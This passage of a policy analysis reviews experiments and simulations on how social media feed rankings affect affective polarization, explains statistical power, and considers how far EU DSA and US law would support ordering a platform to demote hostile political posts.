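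Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility towards the other party. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down in some of the 1,256 participants' feeds and up in others', while a comparison group kept X's order. People who saw fewer of the posts rated the opposing party about 2 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more rated it about 2 degrees colder. *Science* published the results in November 2025.

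Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a claim about one feature of a ranking. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, but Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post and left the rest to X's algorithm. They also tested moving those posts both up and down, whereas Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be unethical. However, the experiment ran for only ten days and does not establish how long the warmer or colder feelings last.

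Tucker, who co-led the academics in the Meta project, welcomed the approach in a commentary with Jenny Allen. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) summarises their argument that experiments on platform features have usually needed the platform's collaboration, which is rarely available.

### Five new rankings over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested three entries from a competition they ran for new ranking designs, plus two designs of their own. They randomly assigned each of 9,386 American users to one of the five designs or to the platforms' normal ranking.

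Each time a user opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which rearranged them and sent them back. The comparison group's posts also went through the server, which always took half a second. Otherwise, people with new rankings would also have had a slower site, and either change could have affected their behaviour.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization |
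|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that cut across expectations, such as liberals taking conservative-sounding positions | Not significant |
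| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

The researchers had planned to analyse the five new rankings together. On average, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues estimate that this reverses about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

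Stray and colleagues call their effect of 1.5 degrees similar to the 2 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But Piccardi's figure is the change in how people rated their opponents, while Stray's is the change in the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other. That gap narrowed partly because people became cooler towards their own side. Someone who had rated the parties 75 and 25, for example, might end up at 74.2 and 25.7. A regulator who wanted people to think better of their opponents should therefore count only the part of the 1.5 degrees that came from warmer ratings of the other side.

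People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. But the researchers found no significant change in support for political violence, empathy with opponents or well-being. Knowledge of the news did not change significantly either, even under the ranking that added news.

People with the new rankings spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X weakens the assumption that a less divisive feed must reduce the time people spend on a platform. X's own formula may not have been the best one even for keeping people on the site.

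Participants with the new feeds also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD) when asked, for example, whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection with someone or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this effect. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that these rankings may have replaced posts people valued with posts from strangers. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' reported experiences.

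These results are the best evidence so far on bridging-based ranking, and they are mixed. Diverse Approval comes closest to the bridging formula described earlier, and its effect on polarization was not significant. But it relied on a language model's predictions of what the two camps would like, which the researchers did not systematically check. A platform could instead use both camps' actual reactions, as X's Community Notes does. Promoting constructive posts worked only when the ranking also demoted hostile ones, although the difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

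The overall effect on polarization is also close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, testing ten outcomes would produce, on average, about one false positive in every two experiments, even if the rankings had no effect. All five estimates showed lower polarization, which is reassuring, but the five rankings shared one comparison group, so a chance difference in that group would have affected every estimate.

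Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar for every ranking, so it probably did not create the effect. But those who stayed were unusually willing to let researchers rearrange their feeds, and 62 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people who mostly scrolled on their phones had less exposure to the new rankings. Google's Jigsaw unit paid part of the costs and built the software that scored posts for two of the rankings.

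### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Political result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 3 months, 2020 | Chronological order | None detected |
| Facebook, 3 months, 2020 | No reshares | None detected, but less news knowledge |
| Facebook, 3 months, 2020 | Fewer like-minded sources | None detected |
| X, 7 weeks, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | Views 0.12 SD further right, polarization unchanged |
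| X, 7 weeks, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | None detected |
| X, 10 days | Hostile posts moved up or down | Opponents rated about 2 degrees colder or warmer |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 6 months, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Polarization 0.027 SD lower |

The Meta experiments and Stray's disagree less than they seem to, because Stray's effect is about the size that Cunningham thinks the Meta experiments could not rule out. Someone who reads the Meta papers as proof that feeds have no effect, and Stray's paper as proof that they do, is mostly reacting to whether a small effect reached statistical significance.

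The larger effects come from X, which carries far more political content than Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier's extension recorded on X were political, compared with 7 per cent for the median Facebook user in 2020. The two teams defined political content differently and had different kinds of participants, but those differences probably don't explain such a wide gap. A ranking algorithm has little political content to reorder if most of the feed is about other subjects.

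Results also depend on what the researchers changed. The Meta experiments changed the order of posts or the kinds of sources people saw, and affected hostile posts only incidentally. A chronological feed on Facebook reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones, so the two changes might have offset each other. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concludes only that chronological feeds may not improve social media. Piccardi and colleagues directly targeted hostile posts and found an effect in ten days.

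This result also limits how much the account-following mechanism can explain. If long use of X fixed people's attitudes permanently, reordering existing users' feeds should have had no effect. The two findings are compatible if feelings respond to what people are reading now and a chronological feed leaves too many partisan attacks in place. Someone who follows fifty partisan accounts still sees their attacks in a chronological feed, while Piccardi's extension demoted attacks even from followed accounts.

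It is harder to explain why switching on "For You" changed people's views without making them more hostile. Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured posts hostile to political opponents, so it would have been reasonable to expect hostility to rise. The additional entertainment in "For You" may have diluted the attacks. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are part of people's identity and change slowly, while opinions on a war or a court case are more flexible. But the feelings of Piccardi's participants changed in ten days, so this can't be the whole explanation.

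Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, doubts that researchers can ever settle such differences by repeating the experiments, because the platforms keep changing. Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, after the experiment there ended, so the experiment tested a version of the service that no longer exists.

### Experiments on open platforms

An extension can change only what its own users see. It can't give creators a reason to write calmer posts, and a platform can break it by redesigning its site. Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that open networks such as Bluesky are better for some experiments. Bluesky already lets outsiders rank its posts, so a researcher could publish two versions of a feed, one that rewards predicted replies and one that doesn't, and randomly assign volunteers to them. Both feeds would run on the researcher's own server, so they would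 reach people on their phones and leave a complete record of what each person was shown. Researchers have already tested alternative feeds on open platforms during major political events.

Openness also makes experiments easier to check. Nobody can rerun Facebook's 2020 algorithm, but a second team could retest a published Bluesky feed with different people in a different year.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have only partial control. Participants could switch to another feed at any time, and the platform's software would keep changing during the experiment. Bluesky's users have also chosen a network that gives them more say over their feeds, so they may react differently from people who have never opened X's settings. An experiment on Bluesky could show that rewarding replies makes some people more hostile, but measuring how much X's own formula does so would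 require an experiment on X.

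## Predicting what a ranking rule would do to a whole population

The experiments so far changed only volunteers' feeds. A rule would change millions of feeds at once and stay in force for years, so its effect could be larger, smaller or different in kind. Felton (2026) draws this distinction in a debate about teenagers' mental health, in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. A trial can show what happens when one teenager quits social media while friends keep using it, but not what would happen if they all quit.

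Political feeds raise the same problem. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out that volunteers with a chronological feed, like Twitter's holdout group, still see posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared, which reduces the measured effect.

Effects can also spread from person to person. In an American experiment on Facebook, users could tell their friends that they had voted. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed four fifths of the total. Hostility may spread less easily than voting, so a regulator can't assume that polarization results scale up by the same ratio. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most experiments on individuals to understate effects on society,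 but accept that some will overstate them.

A rule could also cover more devices and people than a trial does. The five new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested worked only on desktop computers. If participants did 30 per cent of their scrolling there, and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, a rule that also covered phones would have about three times the effect. Nobody has tested whether the effect is proportional to exposure. The analysis left out nearly half of the people who installed the extension, and a rule would apply to people like them too. They may have disliked the new feed more than the other participants did, or they may have just disliked the extension itself.

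An experiment's length also matters, because users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, according to industry experience cited by Stray and colleagues. Their six-month experiment should have been long enough, but Piccardi's ten-day experiment and Gauthier's seven-week one were not. None of the three lasted long enough, or reached enough people, to change what politicians and influencers post.

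### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. To get both, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2/n) SD. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

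people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

An experiment needs about 1,090 people per group to detect an effect of 0.12 SD, and about 17,400, or sixteen times as many, to detect an effect a quarter of that size (0.03 SD).

Surveying people before the experiment as well greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with their later ones, the earlier answers account for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in the later ones. The researchers then need only 36 per cent as many participants, or about 390 per group to detect an effect of 0.12 SD and 6,300 to detect one of 0.03 SD.

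Applying the arithmetic to the published experiments gives a rough estimate of the smallest effect each could reliably detect. The estimates ignore dropout and treat each study as a comparison of two groups.

| Comparison | People | Detectable without a baseline survey | Detectable with one | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 | 0.037 SD | 0.022 SD | None detected |
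| X, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 0.09 SD | 0.055 SD | None detected |
| X, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 0.16 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.12 SD on policy views |
| X, hostile posts moved up or down | 1,256 | 0.16 SD | 0.10 SD | 2 degrees, or roughly 0.1 SD |
| Five new rankings against the normal one | 9,386 | 0.063 SD | 0.038 SD | 0.027 SD |

A baseline survey helps only with the questions it includes. Gauthier and colleagues asked about Trump and Ukraine only at the end, so they had no earlier answers to compare, but they did ask about party feelings at the start. Among people who switched the algorithm on, they estimated an effect on partisanship and polarization of −0.004 SD, and the study would probably have detected an effect of 0.05 SD. The finding that X's algorithm did not raise polarization is therefore firmer than the small sample suggests, although the study could have missed an effect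 as small as Stray's.

The effect Stray found, 0.027 SD, is smaller than the study could reliably detect. If that is the true effect, a repeat study of the same size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. To confirm it for one of the five rankings, a regulator would need about 7,800 people in each group, even with a good baseline survey.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find, and *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) recommends estimating by how much. Suppose switching on X's algorithm really moved policy views by 0.05 SD. Given the experiment's margin of error, only an estimate above about 0.084 SD would have been statistically significant, so any significant result would have overstated the effect by at least two thirds.

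The calculation's answer depends on the assumed true effect, which nobody knows. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, criticises how people use such calculations and notes that Gelman has said he would not use the method in practice. The calculation is a reason to plan for an effect smaller than 0.12 SD when designing a follow-up or predicting what a rule would achieve, but it doesn't show that the X result is wrong.

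### Two draft rules for X

If a regulator ordered X to move all its existing users to the chronological feed, the best prediction is that little would change in the first few months. The X experiment tested something close to this on 3,759 people who had been using "For You", and their political views barely changed.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain why this is weak evidence of what the algorithm did earlier. Long-time users of the language app Duolingo who stopped for a week would keep nearly all their Spanish, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. X's users likewise keep the opinions they have formed and the accounts they have followed.

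The order would still change what people see. After seven weeks, the feeds of people who had switched the algorithm off contained more posts from both liberal news outlets (0.50 SD) and conservative ones (0.28 SD), and fewer from liberal activists. Only 599 participants supplied these data. The evidence gives some support to an order meant to stop feeds crowding out reliable news, but almost none to one meant to change opinions.

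The draft might do more if it covered only new accounts, which would start on the chronological feed and could switch. It would then reach people before the algorithm had introduced them to accounts they go on following. People who moved from the chronological feed to "For You" shifted by 0.12 SD. If new users resemble them, the rule would prevent a shift of that size.

But the prediction for new accounts is inferred from people who had already used X for some time and were among the 24 per cent of participants who had chosen the chronological feed. They may have reacted to the algorithm differently from new users. Felton's distinction between joining and quitting suggests that newcomers could be easier to influence, since they have no settled habits on the platform. Someone who joins X to follow football, though, might see little politics and not change at all.

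Some users would also switch away from a chronological default. In the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had stayed on X's default feed. If the same share of new users kept a chronological default, the average effect among new users would fall from 0.12 to about 0.09 SD. Fewer might keep it, because the chronological feed is less engaging and X could keep prompting people to switch. If 5 per cent of users were new each year, the average effect across all users after the first year would be less than 0.005 SD, too small for any survey to detect. It would grow only as new users replaced old ones.

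A new account also follows nobody, so its chronological feed is empty until X suggests accounts to follow. If a ranking system picks those accounts, it could suggest the same activists that "For You" would have shown. A rule that covered the feed but not the suggestions might therefore have no effect.

### When creators respond

Politicians have no reason to change how they post because of an experiment on a small share of users. Suppose each of a candidate's attacks on opponents reaches 100,000 people and each policy post reaches 60,000. If researchers halve the reach of attacks for 1 per cent of users, an attack still reaches 99,500 people. If a rule halves it for everyone, an attack reaches 50,000, and policy posts become the better use of the candidate's time. Partly because of such incentives, Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than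 their experiment did.

Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, cite research in which some creators believed that algorithms favoured provocative material and adjusted their posts accordingly. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which exposure is a reward for creators, so a platform's decisions about who gets seen also influence how much effort creators make and which kinds of content survive.

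Creators may not respond to a ranking rule in the way a regulator wants. *CHASE* (2026) simulated creators who rewrote documents over 20 rounds to rank higher in a fixed system based on a language model. As the creators adapted, the features that the system rewarded became a poorer guide to quality. The simulation concerned AI search, not social feeds, but a bridging rule would encourage the same behaviour. If software rewarded posts that sound curious and compassionate, campaign staff could write attacks in that tone.

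Measuring creators' responses requires a different kind of experiment, in which whole clusters of connected users get the same ranking. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes a 14-day experiment of this kind at LinkedIn, which tested a ranking meant to bring creators more feedback. Creators posted more actively and were more likely to stay on the platform. The method works, but LinkedIn did not measure political effects, and two weeks is too short to see a political campaign change its strategy. Cluster experiments also need more people, because members of a cluster influence one another and so provide less independent evidence.

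Platform-wide changes are another source of evidence, since they affect creators too. In 2018 Facebook raised the weight of comments and other "meaningful social interactions" and showed fewer posts from public pages. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) examines 193 million posts from pages and groups followed by 1,115 Americans. It concludes that the update sharply raised the political share of these posts, mainly by reducing the non-political part. The data show what the pages and groups posted, not what appeared in anyone's feed, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Still, the case suggests that a rule can raise the political share of a feed without promoting any political posts.

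### What laboratory studies and simulations predict

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, reproduced the feedback between readers and a ranking on a small scale. Each of 1,534 Americans saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum, and clicked one. They could then say whether they would like or share it. Their choices changed the order in which the next participants saw the articles.

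In one version, everybody saw the same list and each click earned an article one point. In the other, users on the left, centre and right had separate lists, and a like or share earned 100 extra points. X's August weights include a comparable gap, with a reply counting as much as 100 openings of a photo.

The personalised version increased clicks on the most extreme articles from the reader's own side by about 20 per cent and reduced clicks on centrist articles by 15 to 20 per cent. People with strong views liked or shared about half of what they clicked, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else. Their tastes therefore had more influence on the ranking, which pushed extreme articles up the list for moderate readers on the same side.

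The experiment measured clicks, not opinions, and it changed personalisation and rewards together. D'Ignazi and colleagues separated their effects only in simulations, where personalisation drove the camps apart more than rewards did. If that holds on real platforms, a cap on points for replies would leave much of the problem in place.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a whole network instead, with 500 users played by a language model. Each had a profile based on an American election survey and could post, repost and follow others. The network soon divided by party, and a tenth of the users gathered at least three quarters of all followers. The researchers then tried six changes, in versions stronger than any real platform would accept:

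| Change | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order for strangers' posts | Attention spread far more evenly | Extreme users gained more influence relative to others |
| Less weight on popular posts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly | Extreme users kept their advantage |
| More posts from the other party | Almost nothing | Users still engaged with their own side |
| Bridging | Extreme users lost much of their advantage, and slightly more people followed the other side | Attention concentrated on fewer posts |
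| Hidden repost and follower counts | Almost nothing | The network stayed divided |
| Hidden profiles | Almost nothing | The network stayed divided |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the way people share posts and gain followers, because they arose without a complex recommendation system. This is only partly convincing, because half of each simulated user's feed was strangers' posts chosen for their popularity, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. The link between extreme views and followers was also weak from the start, with a correlation of 0.11. The researchers call the findings a starting point, since nobody knows how closely a language model imitates a real person's reposting.

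Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, reach a more hopeful result with real data. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulated a chronological feed for between 10 and 100 per cent of users. When all users had this feed, they spread their attention over more sources and the audiences of different camps overlapped more, but the average user made about 1.5 fewer retweets a month. Even when only 10 per cent of users had it, the separation between audiences fell in 86 per cent of the simulations.

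That result matters for the choice between an optional feed and a default, because it suggests that a feed used by only some people could still affect the wider debate. However, Pisani and colleagues chose the 10 per cent at random, whereas people who opt in differ from those who don't. The model also treats each politician's posts as fixed and lets users lose connections but not form new ones, so it leaves out creators' responses and the new follows that seem to explain the X experiment's results.

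The two simulations' results conflict less than they appear to, because Larooij and Törnberg measured whom users chose to follow, while Pisani and colleagues measured how users divided their attention among sources they already retweeted. A chronological feed could spread users' attention across more of those sources without changing whom they follow.

Simulations are most useful for choosing what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes them for that purpose because field tests are slow and expensive. Simulations would be weak evidence for an order, since a platform's lawyers could change a few assumptions and get a different result.

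### Side effects

A chronological feed removes the platform's good ranking decisions along with its bad ones. On Facebook in 2020, it showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources, although the company's emergency measures at the time make the size of the increase uncertain. A rule could let platforms keep demoting spam and proven falsehoods, but they would still decide what counted as either. Existing safeguards may not last without a rule. Bagchi and colleagues cite reporting in which Facebook employees said the company dropped its emergency measures to keep growing.

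People may also use the platform less. Guess and colleagues found that in 2020 the chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Some would regard that as a benefit, but it gives the company a strong reason to fight the rule or make the required feed unpleasant. Pisani and colleagues designed a ranking that increased retweets, but its gains in spreading attention and bringing audiences together were only about a tenth of those from the chronological feed.

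Users who leave a regulated platform may move to a service too small for the DSA's heaviest duties. Suppose someone sees 200 posts a day on a regulated platform, of which 10 per cent attack political opponents. A rule cuts that share to 6 per cent, but the person now sees 60 of their 200 daily posts on a smaller app, where the share is 20 per cent. They see about 20 attacks a day both before and after the rule, yet the platform's own figures would still show an improvement. Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore recommend judging interventions across several platforms at once.

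### Whether a small effect matters

Stray's rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations (SD), which no individual would notice, but a shift that small can still involve many people in a large population. Suppose a platform has 20 million users, their hostility follows a bell curve, and a new ranking lowers everyone's hostility by 0.027 SD. The number of users more than two SD above the old average would fall from about 455,000 to 427,000.

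That calculation assumes that the most hostile people move as much as everyone else. They might not respond to the ranking change, or they might account for most of the average effect. Current experiments are too small to show which is true. Stray and colleagues detected no change in support for political violence.

A platform can also apply a new ranking to all its users every day. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods of reducing hostility narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 5.4 degrees on average, compared with 1.5 for their own rankings. But most of those methods were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects lasted or that anyone could offer the methods to a whole country. No one has shown that the gain from a ranking would add up over the years, and it might level off after a few months as people get used to the new feed.

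An estimate that multiplies a small benefit by millions of users must do the same with the costs. Participants in Stray's experiment reported experiences on the platforms that were 0.038 SD worse, a larger change than the drop in polarization. The case is stronger for the ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones than for the five rankings on average, because its users did not report significantly worse experiences.

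A more intrusive rule needs a larger effect to justify it. A gain of 0.03 SD could support a better optional feed, but it is weak justification for dictating the order of posts to a whole electorate, especially when the error in the estimate could be as large as the gain itself.

### Rankings that change during the study

Platforms replace their ranking models faster than researchers can publish. Gauthier's experiment ran in the summer of 2023, but its results appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, a month after X released code for a rebuilt system. The weights X published in August had changed again by December.

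A change in the middle of a study is harder to spot. Suppose an experiment compares a platform's normal feed with a calmer one for six months. In the first three months, the normal feed shows 12 hostile posts in every 100 and the calmer feed shows 6. The company then lowers the weight its ranking gives to replies, and the normal feed drops to 8 while the calmer feed stays at 6. The average gap over the six months is 4 posts, but the actual gap was 6 before the change and 2 after it. Random assignment does not solve this, because the comparison group's feed changed.

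Researchers could analyse the periods before and after the change separately if they knew its date, but the company may never publish it, as with most of Meta's emergency measures. Reading posts directly from participants' screens, as Stray's extension did, would at least reveal a sudden shift in what the normal feed shows.

A ranking rule would set off further changes. If a company were ordered to cap the weight its algorithm gives replies, it would retrain its model on reactions to the new feed, users would react to what that model showed them, and creators would adjust to both. A prediction made before the order would therefore be most accurate for the first few weeks.

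Some findings should stay true for longer than others. The finding that X's feed favoured conservative posts in 2023 depends on the company's ranking weights, its users and the news that summer. People also feel slightly warmer towards their opponents when they read fewer attacks on them, and this effect would probably hold under a new ranking model because it depends mostly on the readers.

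## How much proof the law requires before a ranking change is ordered

The experiments on hostile posts suggest an obvious order, which would require large platforms to demote such posts during an election. Suppose a regulator drafts one for the six weeks before a national vote, covering posts that insult or demonise a party or its supporters. Users could still find the posts by looking for them. Piccardi's browser extension made a very similar change to volunteers' feeds on X.

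Whether a court would uphold an order to change a ranking algorithm depends heavily on whether the court is in the EU or the United States. EU law lets the Commission act on foreseeable harm but limits how far the remedy may go. In the United States, much depends on whether the order interferes with protected speech. The government needs little evidence to defend an order that doesn't, but it would need more evidence than anyone has to defend one that targets what posts say.

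### What "foreseeable" means

Peers quotes Article 34 of the DSA as covering "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The Commission therefore doesn't have to wait for an election to be harmed, or prove that a feed changed the result of one.

The draft order could cite Milli's finding that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostile posts and Piccardi's finding that such posts make readers about 2 degrees colder towards the other party. A company could object that both studies used American volunteers and that X has since rebuilt its ranking. Those objections make the predicted harm less certain, but it is still foreseeable.

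It is harder to show that colder feelings amount to a negative effect on civic discourse or elections. The nine-country survey described earlier suggests that the Commission would have a better argument in Germany than in Italy.

The DSA does not specify how likely a foreseeable effect has to be, and no EU court appears to have decided the question. Judges might apply the precautionary principle, which EU law follows in public health. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the court now called the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved that it bred dangerous bacteria in people, but it also held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The draft order rests on more than a hypothesis, but the precedent may not carry over, because an antibiotic ban does not restrict speech.

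### Proportionality and political speech

Article 35 requires companies to choose "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and to consider their effect on fundamental rights. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rights requirement to the concern that removing too much content is itself a risk. The Commission must also respect these rights, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and allows only proportionate limits on it.

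EU courts test proportionality by asking whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The draft order could pass the first test if its aim were to reduce hostility, because Piccardi's experiment is direct evidence that a ranking change can do that. If the aim were a fairer election, nobody has shown that the order would work.

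The order would probably fail the comparison with milder measures. A platform could stop ranking posts higher for predicted replies, or offer users a switch that hides partisan attacks, and neither would require an official definition of hostility. Suppose the order made people 2 degrees warmer toward the opposing party and the change to reply ranking made them 1.6 degrees warmer. The Commission would then have to justify policing political opinion to gain the other 0.4 degrees. Nobody has measured the effect of the reply change, so the Commission cannot yet say whether the order is necessary.

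Mistaken demotions add to the damage. Suppose people publish a million political posts a day during the campaign and 100,000 of them are hostile. Software that catches 90 per cent of the hostile posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would demote 90,000 posts correctly and 45,000 by mistake, so a third of the demoted posts would not be hostile. The mistakes would probably include satire and posts that quote an insult to condemn it. Withrow and Weissmann similarly point out that systems designed to block neo-Nazi material may also suppress historical documentaries containing swastikas.

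Even perfect software would not solve the problem, because most hostile posts are legal and the draft order would deliberately target them. In a 2022 case that Poland brought over copyright filters, the EU's Court of Justice accepted automatic filtering only with safeguards, and warned against systems that cannot tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings guide how EU courts read the Charter, has held since *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) that free expression covers ideas that offend, shock or disturb. It gives political speech especially strong protection. *Bowman v United Kingdom* (1998) offers the regulator some help, because the Court accepted that states may restrict speech before an election in ways they normally could not. But the Court ruled against the British limit at issue, which stopped private individuals from spending more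 than £5 on leaflets about candidates.

The regulator's best reply is that demotion is milder than deletion. The posts stay up, their authors' followers can find them, and the order lapses after six weeks. These points would matter more if the regulator had already tried changing the reply weight and found that it didn't help.

### Evidence the Commission has used

The X decision of December 2025 is the only complete public example of the Commission's evidence, and the breaches it covers were fairly easy to prove. According to Fabbri, the Commission described the infringements as "self-explanatory". It ran its own tests as well as using the company answers, studies and interviews mentioned earlier. It calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for "verified" status, too little to check anyone's identity. It also traced the delay in the advert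 archive to the user's browser, which checked for updates exactly 100 times, at two seconds each, before delivering any report. Its own research supported the French study that had found adverts missing from the archive.

The TikTok cases concern effects on people, which are hard to measure directly. In February 2026 the European Commission listed its evidence as TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to questions, a review of the scientific literature, and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction. It did not mention running an experiment of its own. TikTok called the preliminary finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Because the finding is preliminary, no judge has ruled on whether this evidence is enough.

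The November finding on repeated videos shows how the Commission can avoid much of the dispute about cause and effect. It is easier to show that a company has no evidence its safeguards work than to prove that they fail. Isola argues that an effective safeguard has to reduce how often, and for how long, TikTok serves harmful runs of similar videos. TikTok instead reported how many people had adopted its tools.

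The same kinds of evidence could support parts of a case for the draft order:

| Evidence | Case in which the Commission used it | What it could show about hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents and answers | X and TikTok | Whether the platform tested a lower reply weight, and what managers learned |
| Published research | X and TikTok | Whether hostile posts make readers colder |
| Expert interviews | X and TikTok | Whether American results are likely to hold in the country concerned |
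| Tests that outsiders can repeat | X | How many hostile posts new accounts see |

The missing evidence is a comparison between demoting posts by their content and making milder ranking changes. Unless a platform has already run that experiment, the Commission would need to have someone run it before the campaign.

### EU courts and the DSA so far

EU judges have mostly decided whether the DSA's heaviest duties apply to a company. The online shops Zalando and Amazon lost their challenges to being classed as very large platforms, and Peers reports that both have appealed to the Court of Justice. In the Amazon case, the General Court accepted the legislature's view that large marketplaces can pose systemic risks. The court was therefore willing to accept some prediction of risk, but judges usually give a legislature more leeway than they give an authority applying the law to one company.

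In October 2026 the General Court also rejected a challenge by Technius, the company behind the pornography site Stripchat, although the Commission had already dropped the site from its list. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), in Spanish, lists issues including legal certainty, equal treatment, the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard, but none about whether a ranking system caused harm.

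Companies have also tried to suspend their duties while they sue. Amazon won a delay to its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the delay. Two pornography sites failed to get similar delays. A platform that challenged an election order might therefore have to obey it until after the vote, although judges might be more cautious if obeying meant demoting political speech.

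The Commission can lose in court when it gets the procedure wrong. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervisory fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act.

X has asked the General Court to annul its €120 million fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department said on 24 September 2026 it had applied to support X in the case. The Commission replied that it had a "solid case". No judgment seems to have appeared by early December. The ruling could settle how much of the evidence against them companies may see, and whether the Commission can hold Musk personally liable alongside X's parent companies, as Fabbri says it did by borrowing from competition law. It won't settle what counts as foreseeable harm to an election, because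 the fine concerns badges, adverts and researchers' access.

Competition law may also suggest how strictly judges would check a forecast about ranking. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a merger the Commission had blocked over its predicted effects on competition, the Court of Justice required evidence that was accurate, reliable and consistent, and that could support the conclusions drawn from it. By that standard, the Commission could rely on Piccardi's experiment to predict colder feelings for ten days, but it would need further evidence to predict how those feelings would affect an election.

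### When an American feed counts as speech

A platform that challenges an American ranking rule usually has to show that its ranking is expression. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) protects feeds that a company orders by its own standards, such as Facebook's rules against hate speech, but does not decide whether that protection covers feeds that "respond solely to how users act online".

In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether an algorithm expresses anything if it simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like. The judges left that question open. It matters a great deal for engagement-based ranking, which relies mainly on such predictions.

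Real feeds mix the two, as X's does when it applies safety labels as well as scores. Any court that wants to treat the two differently has to decide whether it can separate them.

### California's law on addictive feeds

The main test is California's SB 976, a 2024 law that bars platforms from giving under-18s a feed based on their personal data or past behaviour unless a parent agrees. It allows feeds of accounts a user has chosen to follow, and it doesn't stop platforms from moderating content.

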